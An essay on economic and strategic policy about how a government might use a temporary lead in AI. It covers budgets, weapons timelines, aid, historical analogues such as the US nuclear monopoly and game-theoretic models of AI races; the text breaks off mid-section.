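A one-gigawatt data center costs roughly $45 billion, including its chips, so $200 billion would buy about four. In RAND's model, the threshold for a lasting lead was spending roughly 3 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. That would be $900 billion here, so companies would have to provide most of it. The government could get computing power faster by taking it from other customers. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies fill defense orders first, and chips that are already running could be switched to government use in weeks.

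Weapons take the longest to buy. In June 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported an expected average of almost 12 years from the start of a major weapons program to its first usable capability. Defense plans cover a similar period, and CBO's *DoD's 2026 Budget Request and Plan for Funding* (2026) follows their cost through 2040. A country that starts a new bomber at the start of a 24-month lead will still be designing it when the lead ends.

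Making more of an existing weapon is faster, but can still take years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army had money and an urgent reason to make more 155-millimeter artillery shells, which are simple compared with missiles. Even so, it raised production only from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about 40,000 three years later. Production of small drones can grow faster. Ukraine made about two million in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before, largely from parts that commercial suppliers already produced.

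Payments to people can begin almost immediately. In 2020, the first pandemic relief payments reached American bank accounts about two weeks after the president signed the law. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab considers support of around $42,000 for each displaced worker, the average value of retirement benefits. At that level, $200 billion would support 4.8 million people. Unemployment of 12 percent, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, would put about 13 million more Americans out of work than now. Supporting them would cost about $540 billion a year, more than the $408 billion rise in annual revenue. Over the long run, however, the Yale figures show federal debt reaching 112 percent of GDP with the AI surge and this support, compared with 118 percent without the surge.

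Support for workers who lose their jobs to automation may be necessary for the growth to continue, though it gives no direct advantage over another country. If millions of people lose their jobs within a year, they can vote for a government that stops the automation. CNAS recommends programs to cushion the effects for a similar reason, to prevent social breakdown.

### Sharing the gains

Giving allies access to AI is cheap compared with weapons. Subscriptions at $20 a month for 100 million people would cost $24 billion a year and could start within days. Access helps the economies of rich countries much sooner than those of poor ones. ChatGDP, a blog on economic growth, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to run. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, saving the employer $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would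 lose $48,000.

ChatGDP uses this to estimate how far poorer countries lag behind. If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, they become worth buying in the poor country about ten years later, after a little over three halvings. Under this model, a subsidy covering half their cost would bring adoption forward by three years. ChatGDP's central estimate is that adopting productive AI one year sooner would be worth $42.6 trillion to low- and middle-income countries outside China. The estimate assumes that AI and robots can eventually do nearly all work, and most of the benefit would come long after a short lead had ended.

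The offer could work sooner as diplomacy. Governments choosing between American and Chinese AI would decide partly on price and conditions, and CNAS advises the United States to offer alternatives that don't unnecessarily restrict other countries' choices. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher taxes worldwide on the most profitable companies, because most countries could lose tax revenue to AI without being home to the companies that profit from it. Countries would have to agree on a tax rate, so the tax is unlikely to be ready within 24 months.

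A leader could also offer something to its rival, but cash would be expensive. China's economy produces about $20 trillion a year, and compensating it fully for one year of growing at 2 percent instead of 10 would cost $1.6 trillion annually, four times the leader's extra revenue. Even a transfer of 1 percent of the leader's GDP, or $330 billion a year, would use up most of that revenue. Access to AI would cost far less, because the leader would pay only to run a model it had already trained, but it would also give the rival a chance to distill the model.

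Another possibility is to give foreign governments a share in the companies that profit. Korinek and Lockwood discuss sovereign wealth funds that invest in AI, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. They propose these to spread the benefits of AI broadly, but a treaty could also use them to pay foreign governments. A share in future profits costs little during the lead and pays out only if the growth comes. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. This might let a leader share medicines and industrial software while keeping its military systems to itself.

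These offers would be hard to fit into a lead of 12 months. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate the New START nuclear treaty, from spring 2009 to April 2010, and didn't bring it into force until February 2011, even with decades of earlier treaties to build on. Starting talks before the lead begins would help. According to CNAS, American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel on AI. But CNAS also wants the United States to make sure its technology doesn't aid Chinese AI development, which would rule out much of what the United States could offer.

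### Slowing down, or doing nothing special

A government could use its lead to pause for safety checks. If its economy would otherwise grow at 10 percent, waiting six months would leave output about 4 percent lower than it would have been, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year. The checks themselves would cost much less. But as Aschenbrenner noted, only a country with a long enough lead can pause without losing it.

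Jackson argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that safety can be an advantage. The winner of an AI race receives the benefits gradually, and accidents and misuse reduce them. A country that gets the technology later but manages the risks better could therefore come out ahead. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent in both countries, but accidents cost the leader 2 points a year and the follower only 1. With an eight-month lead, the leader's economy would be about 4 percent larger when the follower got the same AI, and the follower would overtake it about four years later. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and don't predict how large the damage will be, but they show that a country can easily lose a small lead through carelessness.

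Finally, the government could start no new program and let the money reduce the deficit. The first year's $200 billion would reduce it by a tenth. Tax cuts and checks would be politically easier. In the fall of 2026, Ma reports, President Trump called for a $5,000 "dividend" to Americans if his party won the midterm elections. $200 billion would cover that payment for 40 million people, fewer than one adult in six. Starting no new program also leaves more than 80 percent of the extra output with companies and households. If they invest it in more AI and factories, the country may gain more than it would from a hurried government program.

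### Using the AI itself

All of the revenue comes from taxing the income earned by selling AI's work. The government could instead use the AI directly. Suppose the country's data centers can run the equivalent of 10 million skilled workers. Taking 5 percent of that capacity would give the government the equivalent of 500,000 workers, many times the number of scientists and engineers in the Defense Department's laboratories. If each would otherwise have produced $100,000 a year for the economy, the cost is $50 billion a year in lost output, and the work can begin within weeks.

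For hacking, intelligence analysis and other software work, such as improving the programs that guide existing drones, this matters much sooner than tax revenue. CNAS's conditions still apply, so the AI has to be good at the task, and the government has to trust it with classified data and give it something it is allowed to act on. Private companies own the systems, so the government also needs contracts with them or emergency powers over them. These steps may take months, but a government can prepare for many of them before the lead begins.

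Hardware benefits less because faster research doesn't speed up testing and production. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would compress a century of military technology into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, an eight-month lead would produce almost seven years' worth of military research. But if a 12-year weapons program is half research and design and half testing and production, speeding up the first half tenfold still leaves a program of 6.6 years. The leader would have excellent designs but very few finished weapons when its rival got AI that could produce similar designs.

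Using the AI for AI research might do more, because it could lengthen the lead and give slower projects time to finish. The AI could also look for faults in its successors, which would shorten a safety pause. Both uses compete with commercial customers for chips, so a government that chose them would have lower GDP growth and less tax revenue during the lead.

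## Historical cases: what governments did with fast growth or a technological lead

Some governments have had a technological lead, and some have had growth of 10 percent or more. In the four cases below, no government got both at once from a new technology, so each case resembles only part of what AI might bring.

**Growth and technological leads in four cases**

| Case | Average growth per year | Size of the economy at the end (start = 1) | Technological lead |
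|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1945–1949 | −2.5 percent | 0.9 | Four years, in atomic weapons |
| China, 1980–2010 | About 10 percent | 17 | None |
| United States, 1941–1944 | 14.5 percent | 1.5 | Long-standing, in mass production |
| Britain, 1780–1830 | About 1.7 percent | 2.4 | Many decades, in textiles, iron and steam |

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949. The United States also made about half of the world's manufactured goods, largely because the war had ruined its competitors. The economic historian Alexander Field, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), notes that the Soviet Union had lost 20 million people and that England had sold off much of what it owned overseas. The American economy shrank after 1945, when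 the government cut most of its weapons purchases.

After the war, President Truman and Congress mostly disarmed. Annual defense spending fell from $83 billion in fiscal 1945 to $9 billion in fiscal 1948, or from 37 percent of GDP to less than 4 percent. The armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. The government was also slow to build atomic bombs. It had nine in July 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in July 1948, so for most of its nuclear monopoly it had too few to be sure of winning a war against the Soviet Union.

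The United States gave some of its wealth to its allies. Secretary of State George Marshall proposed a recovery program for Europe in a speech in June 1947, and Congress approved it in April 1948. The Marshall Plan sent about $13 billion to Western Europe over four years, a little over 1 percent of American GDP a year. The United States also offered aid to the Soviet Union, which refused it and made its satellites refuse too. Although the program was popular, it took ten months to become law, which is longer than the current American lead in AI.

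The government also tried to trade its monopoly for international control. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime science, warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for control between July 1944 and June 1946, starting with one by the physicist Niels Bohr a year before the first American test.

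The most ambitious proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. It would have given an international authority a worldwide monopoly in most major areas of atomic energy, according to OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department. The authority would own the dangerous materials on the grounds that inspectors probably could not police everyone else, according to a history from the Y-12 nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

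The Soviet Union answered with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs first. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first, and neither could be sure that the other would keep its word. The earlier report had also depended on Soviet cooperation, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, so the talks might have failed even without Baruch's changes. Baruch didn't present the plan until June 14, 1946, 11 months after the first test. By then, more than a fifth of the time that the United States would be the only country with the bomb had passed, and Stalin's bomb program was well under way.

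Some Americans wanted to use the bomb before the Soviet Union had one. The historian Gentile writes that support for preventive war became widespread among planners, although leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the idea of striking first. Truman never adopted preventive war as policy. In 1948 his army secretary, Kenneth Royall, was still asking who could order an atomic attack and under what circumstances, according to a book extract published by CrimeReads. The United States had been the only country with the bomb for almost three years and had no official policy on when to use it.

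The loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. Time's *Background For War* reports that Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should consider "a war of aggression for peace" and that the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for a similar proposal. The mathematician John von Neumann favored a strike on Moscow. Gwern Branwen concedes that such a strike could in theory have kept the monopoly, but thinks it was never going to happen.

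The American nuclear monopoly didn't intimidate Stalin as much as Truman had hoped. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* says that Truman expected a great geopolitical advantage and did not foresee how vehemently Stalin would react. Stalin made the bomb a top priority in August 1945, despite the ruined Soviet economy, and his spies supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. According to the University of Groningen's *The Atomic Age*, Communist-dominated governments controlled six eastern European countries and the Soviet zone of Germany within three years of the war's end. The American bomb may have kept Soviet troops out of Western Europe, but we can't know what Stalin would have done without it.

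American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The government increased spending only after it had lost its lead. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and defense spending nearly quadrupled by 1953, mainly because of the Korean War.

Unlike an atomic bomb, AI might help design its successor and run factories. The leader could also use AI sooner, because a company that has trained one AI can run many thousands of copies almost at once, whereas building 50 bombs took three years. On the other hand, today's AI lead of four to nine months is at most a fifth as long as the nuclear monopoly. Soviet engineers with stolen drawings still had to find uranium and build reactors, while a rival with a stolen AI model needs only enough computers to run it.

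### China's growth, 1980–2010

China's growth has averaged almost 10 percent a year since 1978, according to the World Bank. At that rate an economy becomes 17 times as large in 30 years. Chinese government statistics show the country's share of the world economy rising from 1.7 percent in 1978 to 16.9 percent in 2023.

For the first two decades, China's government ranked the military last among its four "modernizations," behind agriculture, industry, and science and technology, according to *Military expenditure* (Perlo-Freeman, Cooper and colleagues, 2011). The official defense budget fell from 4.6 percent of GDP in 1978 to 1.7 percent in 1987 and 1.4 percent in 2007. But the economy was about 15 times as large in 2007 as in 1978, so the defense budget still grew to about four and a half times its 1978 size after inflation.

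China's official military budget leaves out some spending. Tian and Su (2021), in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, note that many Western analysts have thought since the late 1990s that it omits major military activities. Their institute, SIPRI in Stockholm, estimated total spending in 2010 at 809 billion yuan, about 50 percent more than the official 532 billion. By SIPRI's estimates, too, economic growth accounted for most of the increase in spending. Perlo-Freeman and colleagues report that military spending rose 189 percent after inflation between 2001 and 2010 while staying between 2.0 and 2.2 percent of GDP.

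Fast growth let China's government raise military and social spending together instead of choosing between them. Much of the military spending went to better pay and living conditions for soldiers and to modern electronics. 9DASHLINE's *Ten-year review of China's defence budget* finds that military spending has followed GDP growth and modernization plans over three decades, largely regardless of international tensions.

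Suppose two countries each start with a GDP of 100 and spend 2 percent of it on their militaries. If one grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 2 percent, after 30 years the faster country's military budget is 35 and the slower one's is 3.6. The slower country would have to spend 19 percent of its GDP to match the faster one. Perlo-Freeman and colleagues cite an estimate that the Soviet Union spent at least 18 percent of national income on its military in the 1980s, shortly before it collapsed. But this advantage builds slowly. After one year the budgets are 2.20 and 2.04, and after five they are 3.2 and 2.2.

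China's rivals had decades to respond but mostly chose to trade with it. The United States and European governments stopped selling it arms after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but their companies kept building factories there, and the United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Perlo-Freeman and colleagues found that by about 2010 the United States, India and Japan were expressing concern about Chinese military power and responding to it. The United States did not impose sweeping controls on advanced chips until October 2022, 44 years after the reforms began.

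This delay is understandable because China started small, its growth made money for other countries, and no single year's growth changed the balance of power much. Its government also had good reason to keep the military budget modest while the country was weak.

A country that led in AI would start from a very different position than China did. The American economy is already very large, so a jump to 10 percent growth there would alarm rivals much sooner. A country at the frontier also has to invent its own technology, while China could copy much of what it needed. And China's growth came with steelworks and shipyards that the government could also use to build a navy, whereas growth that began in software would be harder to turn into ships.

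### The American war economy, 1941–1944

US output grew by 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942, 17.0 percent in 1943 and 7.9 percent in 1944. The country reached these rates, which forecasters now associate with advanced AI, using 1940s technology.

It could do so largely because the Depression had left many people without work. Unemployment was 14.6 percent in 1940 and still 9.9 percent in 1941. Between 1941 and 1944, the number of people at work, including soldiers, rose from about 52 million to 65 million. More than a third of the increase came from the unemployed. The rest were mostly people who had not been looking for work, such as housewives, students and the retired.

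The average factory week also rose, from about 41 hours to 45. If everyone's hours had risen in the same proportion, total labor would have increased by about 40 percent. Output rose by 50 percent, so extra labor can explain most of the growth, and output per hour would have risen by only a little over 2 percent a year.

Factories had slack too, since many ran only one shift a day and could add a second or third. But the government also paid for many new factories. According to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025), government-owned plant and equipment was equal to 8 percent of the country's private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 percent in 1944.

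Factories probably became less efficient during the boom. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944. At that rate, the same labor and machines would have produced about a tenth less by 1944. Firms had to make unfamiliar products quickly, and they hoarded scarce materials while other firms' production lines stood idle.

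The economist Robert Gordon disagrees, arguing that wartime manufacturers learned to produce much more efficiently and kept what they had learned. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) replies that most of the learning concerned particular ships and aircraft, which the manufacturers soon stopped making.

Part of the dispute is about how to count weapons. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the B-24 but flew farther and carried more. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflects a better product, and productivity may not have fallen. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable, because the country was making mostly civilian goods in both years. It still shows productivity falling, by 0.55 percent a year in the 2018 paper and by 1.4 percent a year in his later work, which counts the government's factories.

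The government redirected production quickly. By Field's account, barely 5 percent of defense spending between 1940 and the end of the war came before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Mobilization peaked 23 months later, in November 1943. In 1944 about 40 percent of manufacturing went into munitions, and the armed forces grew from 1.6 million people in 1941 to more than 12 million in 1945. Car makers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942. Three years earlier, the industry had used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber.

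Preparations for this buildup had begun before Pearl Harbor. British and French orders had already paid for aircraft factories, and Congress had approved a draft in September 1940 and aid to the Allies in March 1941. An eight-month lead beginning at Pearl Harbor would have ended in August 1942, 15 months before the peak.

Japan's leaders reacted to American growth before most of it had happened. In July 1940, Congress approved a huge expansion of the navy. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 percent of the American one in 1941 to 30 percent by 1944. An American oil embargo made waiting even less attractive, so Japan attacked while its leaders still thought they had a chance. During the war, both Germany and Japan greatly increased weapons production but could not keep up.

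Growth from AI wouldn't depend on idle workers, because AI would supply extra labor itself, but it could also put people out of work. Unemployment reaches 12 percent in Anthropic's extreme scenario, between the American rates of 1940 and 1941, so a government might again find millions of people it could put to work on something else. Many of them would be office workers with no experience building ships, but many of the people who built ships in 1943 had also started with none. The government might lack the public's consent, however. Americans accepted rationing and government control of factories because the country was at war, and a lead in AI would probably not persuade them to do so again.

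### Britain's industrial lead

Britain grew slowly during the Industrial Revolution, by about 1.3 percent a year from 1780 to 1801 and 2 percent a year over the next three decades, but its economy stayed larger than America's until the 1870s. If a leader's economy grows 1.7 percent a year and a rival's grows 0.7 percent, the ratio of the leader's economy to the rival's rises by 64 percent in 50 years. If the leader grows 10 percent a year and the rival 2 percent, the same increase takes six and a half years.

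The British government tried to protect its lead by law. Parliament passed ten major acts between 1695 and 1799 against exporting machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, according to *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973). The acts covered clocks, glass, pottery and metalworking as well as textiles. An act of 1749 made it a crime to entice a worker in any manufacturing trade to emigrate. Parliament repealed many of these rules in 1824 and 1825 and ended the controls on machinery exports in 1843.

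Foreigners found ways around Britain's restrictions. French manufacturers or their agents visited English factories and offered the workers high wages. Some then sent their recruits back to fetch the newest machines and more workers. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire for the United States after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a man £100 for a textile machine. He helped build the country's first successful water-powered cotton mill. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, obtained the design of the power loom in 1810 and 1811.

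Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes that the policy became more and more contradictory and impossible to enforce. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* recounts that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it. It adds that American officials today are far better at enforcement, and that many foreign firms obey American export rules because they fear the penalties. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* says many British manufacturers objected that the bans limited their sales and would encourage other countries to make their own machines.

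The bans may still have slowed the spread of technology. Britain kept most of its engineers and skilled workers from emigrating, according to the American Economic Association's (2017) account of a study by the economist Réka Juhász. According to an LSE article on cotton, British engineers and entrepreneurs set up many of the first mills abroad. Both can be true, because a rival needs only a few people who can build a mill and teach others how.

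Machines were often useless without people who knew how they worked. In 1783 somebody shipped a spinning mule, a machine that made fine yarn, to Philadelphia, but the mechanic there failed to assemble it. AI models are much easier to copy, since a thief with the files and the right chips can run them without the engineers who trained them, though improving them still takes skilled people.

Juhász's study also suggests that cutting a rival off can strengthen it. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade kept British goods out of parts of France. Cotton spinners there, especially in the north, learned to compete while protected, and French cotton exports kept growing after the blockade ended. The blockade banned British products, not machinery, but American chip controls have a similar effect when they leave Chinese chipmakers with less foreign competition at home. In AI the rival may have less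 time to benefit, because the leader's technology improves much faster than cotton machinery did.

### Ding's argument about adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his 2024 book that a country rises when it spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. He thinks Britain became powerful this way rather than by guarding inventions. The country that invents the technology or dominates the newest industry may not gain the most.

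Britain trained many mechanics and engineers, who introduced machinery into one trade after another. In the late nineteenth century, German chemists led the world, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japan dominated much of consumer electronics, while American firms adopted computers more widely. Ding attributes each case to what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. He expects the United States to do well in AI for the same reason and thinks its policymakers worry too much about leaks to China.

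Several scholars question this in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of the book. Daniel Drezner mainly objects that the theory explains the past but helps little with the present, because nobody can be certain in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can estimate this early, for example from how many kinds of patents mention a technology. Drezner's point about uncertainty is weak for AI, because people already use it in many industries.

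Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the more serious objection that Ding doesn't specify which kinds of training system will work, so he risks calling a system effective because its country succeeded. David Kang adds that Japan had far fewer people than the United States and was never likely to overtake it, however well it used computers. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real, since its GDP reached 71 percent of America's in the early 1990s. But that doesn't show that computers decided the outcome.

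Drezner also points out that the theory puts the causes of a power shift decades before the shift. If Ding is right, and AI spreads as earlier technologies did, an eight-month lead in building it matters much less than the next 20 years of using it. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. A government that expects AI to handle most of its own adoption has less need for the many engineers Ding's theory calls for, and more reason to care who gets the AI first.

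### The limits of four chosen cases

What a government does with growth depends heavily on who governs, so different cases could have led to a different conclusion. Japan showed restraint similar to China's. Its economy grew by more than 9 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and for much of that time it spent only about 1 percent of its GDP on defense. But Germany's economy grew by roughly 8 percent a year between 1933 and 1938, and its government raised military spending from less than 2 percent of output to more than 15 percent and then started a world war.

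The American monopoly shows that a country can be the only one with the most powerful weapon, have by far the largest economy, and still fail to stop its main rival from catching up. The war economy shows that a government can turn two fifths of a country's manufacturing over to weapons within three years. Four cases are too few to estimate how likely either outcome is next time.

There are also too few historical cases to tell which causes mattered. Truman may have held back because he had few bombs, because Americans were tired of war, because he thought a first strike was wrong, or because he expected the monopoly to last longer. A government leading in AI could have the same moral objections and an equally tired public, but it might have many usable weapons within weeks. If Truman held back mainly because he had few bombs, his restraint is a poor guide to what that government would do.

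## Models of strategic choice: how expected growth changes incentives

With a model, we can change one reason for restraint at a time and see whether the decision changes, whereas we can't rerun the late 1940s to find out which of Truman's reasons mattered most. The simplest case is a government with no rival, which only has to decide whether fast growth is worth the danger that comes with it.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by 10 percent for every year it runs. Each year of use also brings a small chance that everyone dies. It is worth running the AI for another year as long as

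*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth the AI brings, *δ* (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. Typical estimates for the United States put a year of life at about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. So if growth is 10 percent a year, the AI is not worth turning on at all when the yearly chance of extinction is above 1.7 percent.

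If the risk is lower, the question is when to stop taking it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point the same risk is no longer worth taking. That point depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls with wealth. Jones calls this *γ* (gamma), and a higher number means a faster fall. It is the same quantity as *θ* in the interest-rate test.

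The first three columns of results in the table assume a risk of 1 percent a year. The last two use a second version of the model, in which all the risk comes when people first turn the AI on.

**How much risk of extinction is worth taking for growth of 10 percent**

| *γ* | Years of use | Consumption at the end (start = 1) | Total risk accepted | Highest one-time risk worth taking | Same, if AI also doubles life expectancy |
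|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 percent | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

Faster growth does little to raise the highest acceptable one-time risk when *γ* is 2 or more. With *γ* at 2, even an AI that immediately gave everyone infinite consumption would raise it only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because rich people gain little from more consumption. Longer lives matter much more, because lives are also what is at risk. A government that wanted to justify a risky AI would therefore have a better argument if it cited medical benefits, such as cures for cancer, than if it cited GDP growth.

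Jones's yearly risk of 1 percent is only an illustration. At 2 percent, the best choice is to stop immediately for every value of *γ* in the table. The result therefore depends heavily on a number that experts disagree about, but the rule still shows how a given estimate should affect the decision.

### What caution is worth

Jones also notes that delaying an AI may be best while people can still make it safer. His numbers can be used to estimate roughly when a leader should use part of its lead for such a delay. With growth of 10 percent, a six-month pause lowers later output by about 4 percent. With *v* at 6, the pause is worth that loss if it lowers the chance of extinction by about two thirds of a percentage point. At 30 percent growth, the loss is about 11 percent, and the pause must lower the chance of extinction by nearly 2 percentage points. The online post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth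 vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's model to pauses, and its corrected calculations show that pausing is best in some cases.

A government can also spend money to reduce the risk from AI. Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, values avoiding a 1 percent risk of death at about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is $300 billion a year, 1.5 times the extra revenue from a first year of 10 percent growth.

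These calculations leave out a rival, but a pause lowers the risk only if nobody else runs an equally dangerous AI in the meantime. Timothy Currie's bachelor's thesis therefore extends models like Jones's to a race in which coming first is worth more than coming second.

### Two countries in a race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce such a race to four numbers. Two countries choose at the same time between developing AGI carefully and developing it fast. The country that gets AGI first receives *F*, and the other receives *S*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one is careful, its chance falls to *x*. And if either country goes fast, both lose *H*, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or war. (The letters here differ from those in the report.)

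A country that speeds up while its rival stays careful raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains from doing so if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*F* − *S*) > *H*

When this holds, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast, although both would be better off if both were careful. When *H* is larger than the left-hand side, the race is a coordination game. Neither country wants to speed up first, so careful development is stable once both have settled on it.

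A race is also stable. Once one country goes fast, both bear the harm *H*, so the other would only lower its chance of coming first by being careful. This assumes that one fast program is as dangerous as two. If a second fast program added to the danger, a country might stay careful even while its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this change among those that could alter their results.

How tempting it is to race depends on *F* − *S*, the gap between coming first and coming second. A larger growth prize increases the temptation only if it widens that gap. The table shows one country's expected payoff, using illustrative numbers with *x* = 0.2 and *H* = 10.

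**Payoffs in a race for different growth prizes**

| | Small prize | Large prize, winner keeps it | Large prize, gains spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of coming first | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Value of coming second | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Both countries are careful | 20 | 55 | 95 |
| It races, rival is careful | 16 | 72 | 88 |
| It is careful, rival races | 4 | 18 | 82 |
| Both countries race | 10 | 45 | 85 |
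| Best choice if the rival is careful | Be careful | Race | Be careful |

With the small prize, a country that races against a careful rival loses 4 points. If the prize is larger and the winner keeps nearly all of it, the country gains 17 points by racing. If the same large prize spreads to both countries, it loses 7 points by racing, so the temptation to race is weaker than with the small prize.

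Growth from AI looks more like the last column than the middle one, because an eight-month head start at 10 percent growth makes the leader's economy only about 5 percent larger. That gain is little reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe. A government could still think the middle column applies if it expected to keep the technology to itself or to hold a lasting lead like those in Sytsma's model, or if it cared mainly about weapons.

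Larger prizes also mean that a catastrophe would destroy more. Suppose racing brings a 10 percent chance that both countries lose everything, in place of the fixed harm. If the prizes for first and second place are 30 and 10, then against a careful rival, racing is worth 23.4 and being careful is worth 20. If the prizes are 100 and 80, racing against a careful rival is worth 86.4 and being careful is worth 90. Caution becomes the better choice because both countries have more to lose, even though the gap between first and second is still 20.

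The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* disputes the common description of this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on what governments believe about *F*, *S* and *H*, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs about them. If one government thinks the harm is small and the other thinks it is large, the more cautious government has to expect a race.

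### Repeating the choice

Countries can change their speed during a race, so the RAND report also models one with many rounds. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries earn something from the AI they already have.

If each country picks a speed and keeps to it, restraint lasts when careful development earns enough extra before AGI arrives to make up for what racing would gain on its arrival. In the table's middle column, a country that races alone gains 17 points when AGI arrives. To offset that gain, careful development has to earn 0.9 points more per round than racing alone if the chance of arrival is 5 percent a round, and 17 points more if the chance is 50 percent.

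Restraint may not earn a country more than racing, because a country that develops AI faster usually has better products to sell. Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can respond to each other. They might agree that both will be careful, and that if either one cheats, both will race from then on. As long as AGI is far enough away, restraint then only has to earn more than a race between the two would, which it might do by preventing accidents. For this to work, each country has to be able to see what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

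The threat of future punishment is weakest when AGI is close, since there may be few rounds left for punishment. The RAND report assumes the chance of AGI arriving stays constant. If both governments thought it was rising, an agreement that had lasted for years could fail in the last few months before AGI.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, gives the United States and China a more hostile choice, between cooperation and sabotage. The game starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does best by sabotaging a rival that cooperates, and worst by cooperating with a rival that sabotages it. Economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in equilibrium both choose sabotage. Higher growth isn't enough to produce cooperation, because each country would still gain by sabotaging the other.

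Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs to the model, and finds that each makes competition worse. The conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals. He means only cooperation to keep dangerous AI from spreading.

The two RAND papers thus reach different conclusions about repetition. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) suggests one reason repetition can fail to sustain cooperation. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting again tomorrow doesn't help, because the one who gets shot won't be there to retaliate. In an AI race, the other side can punish cheating later if the cheating brings only a temporary advantage, but may be unable to if it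 brings a weapon that ends the contest.

### Why a rival might attack

A country that is falling behind can also attack. War between rational states is puzzling because it destroys things they could have divided between them. One explanation is what political scientists call a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely want to promise not to use its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong.

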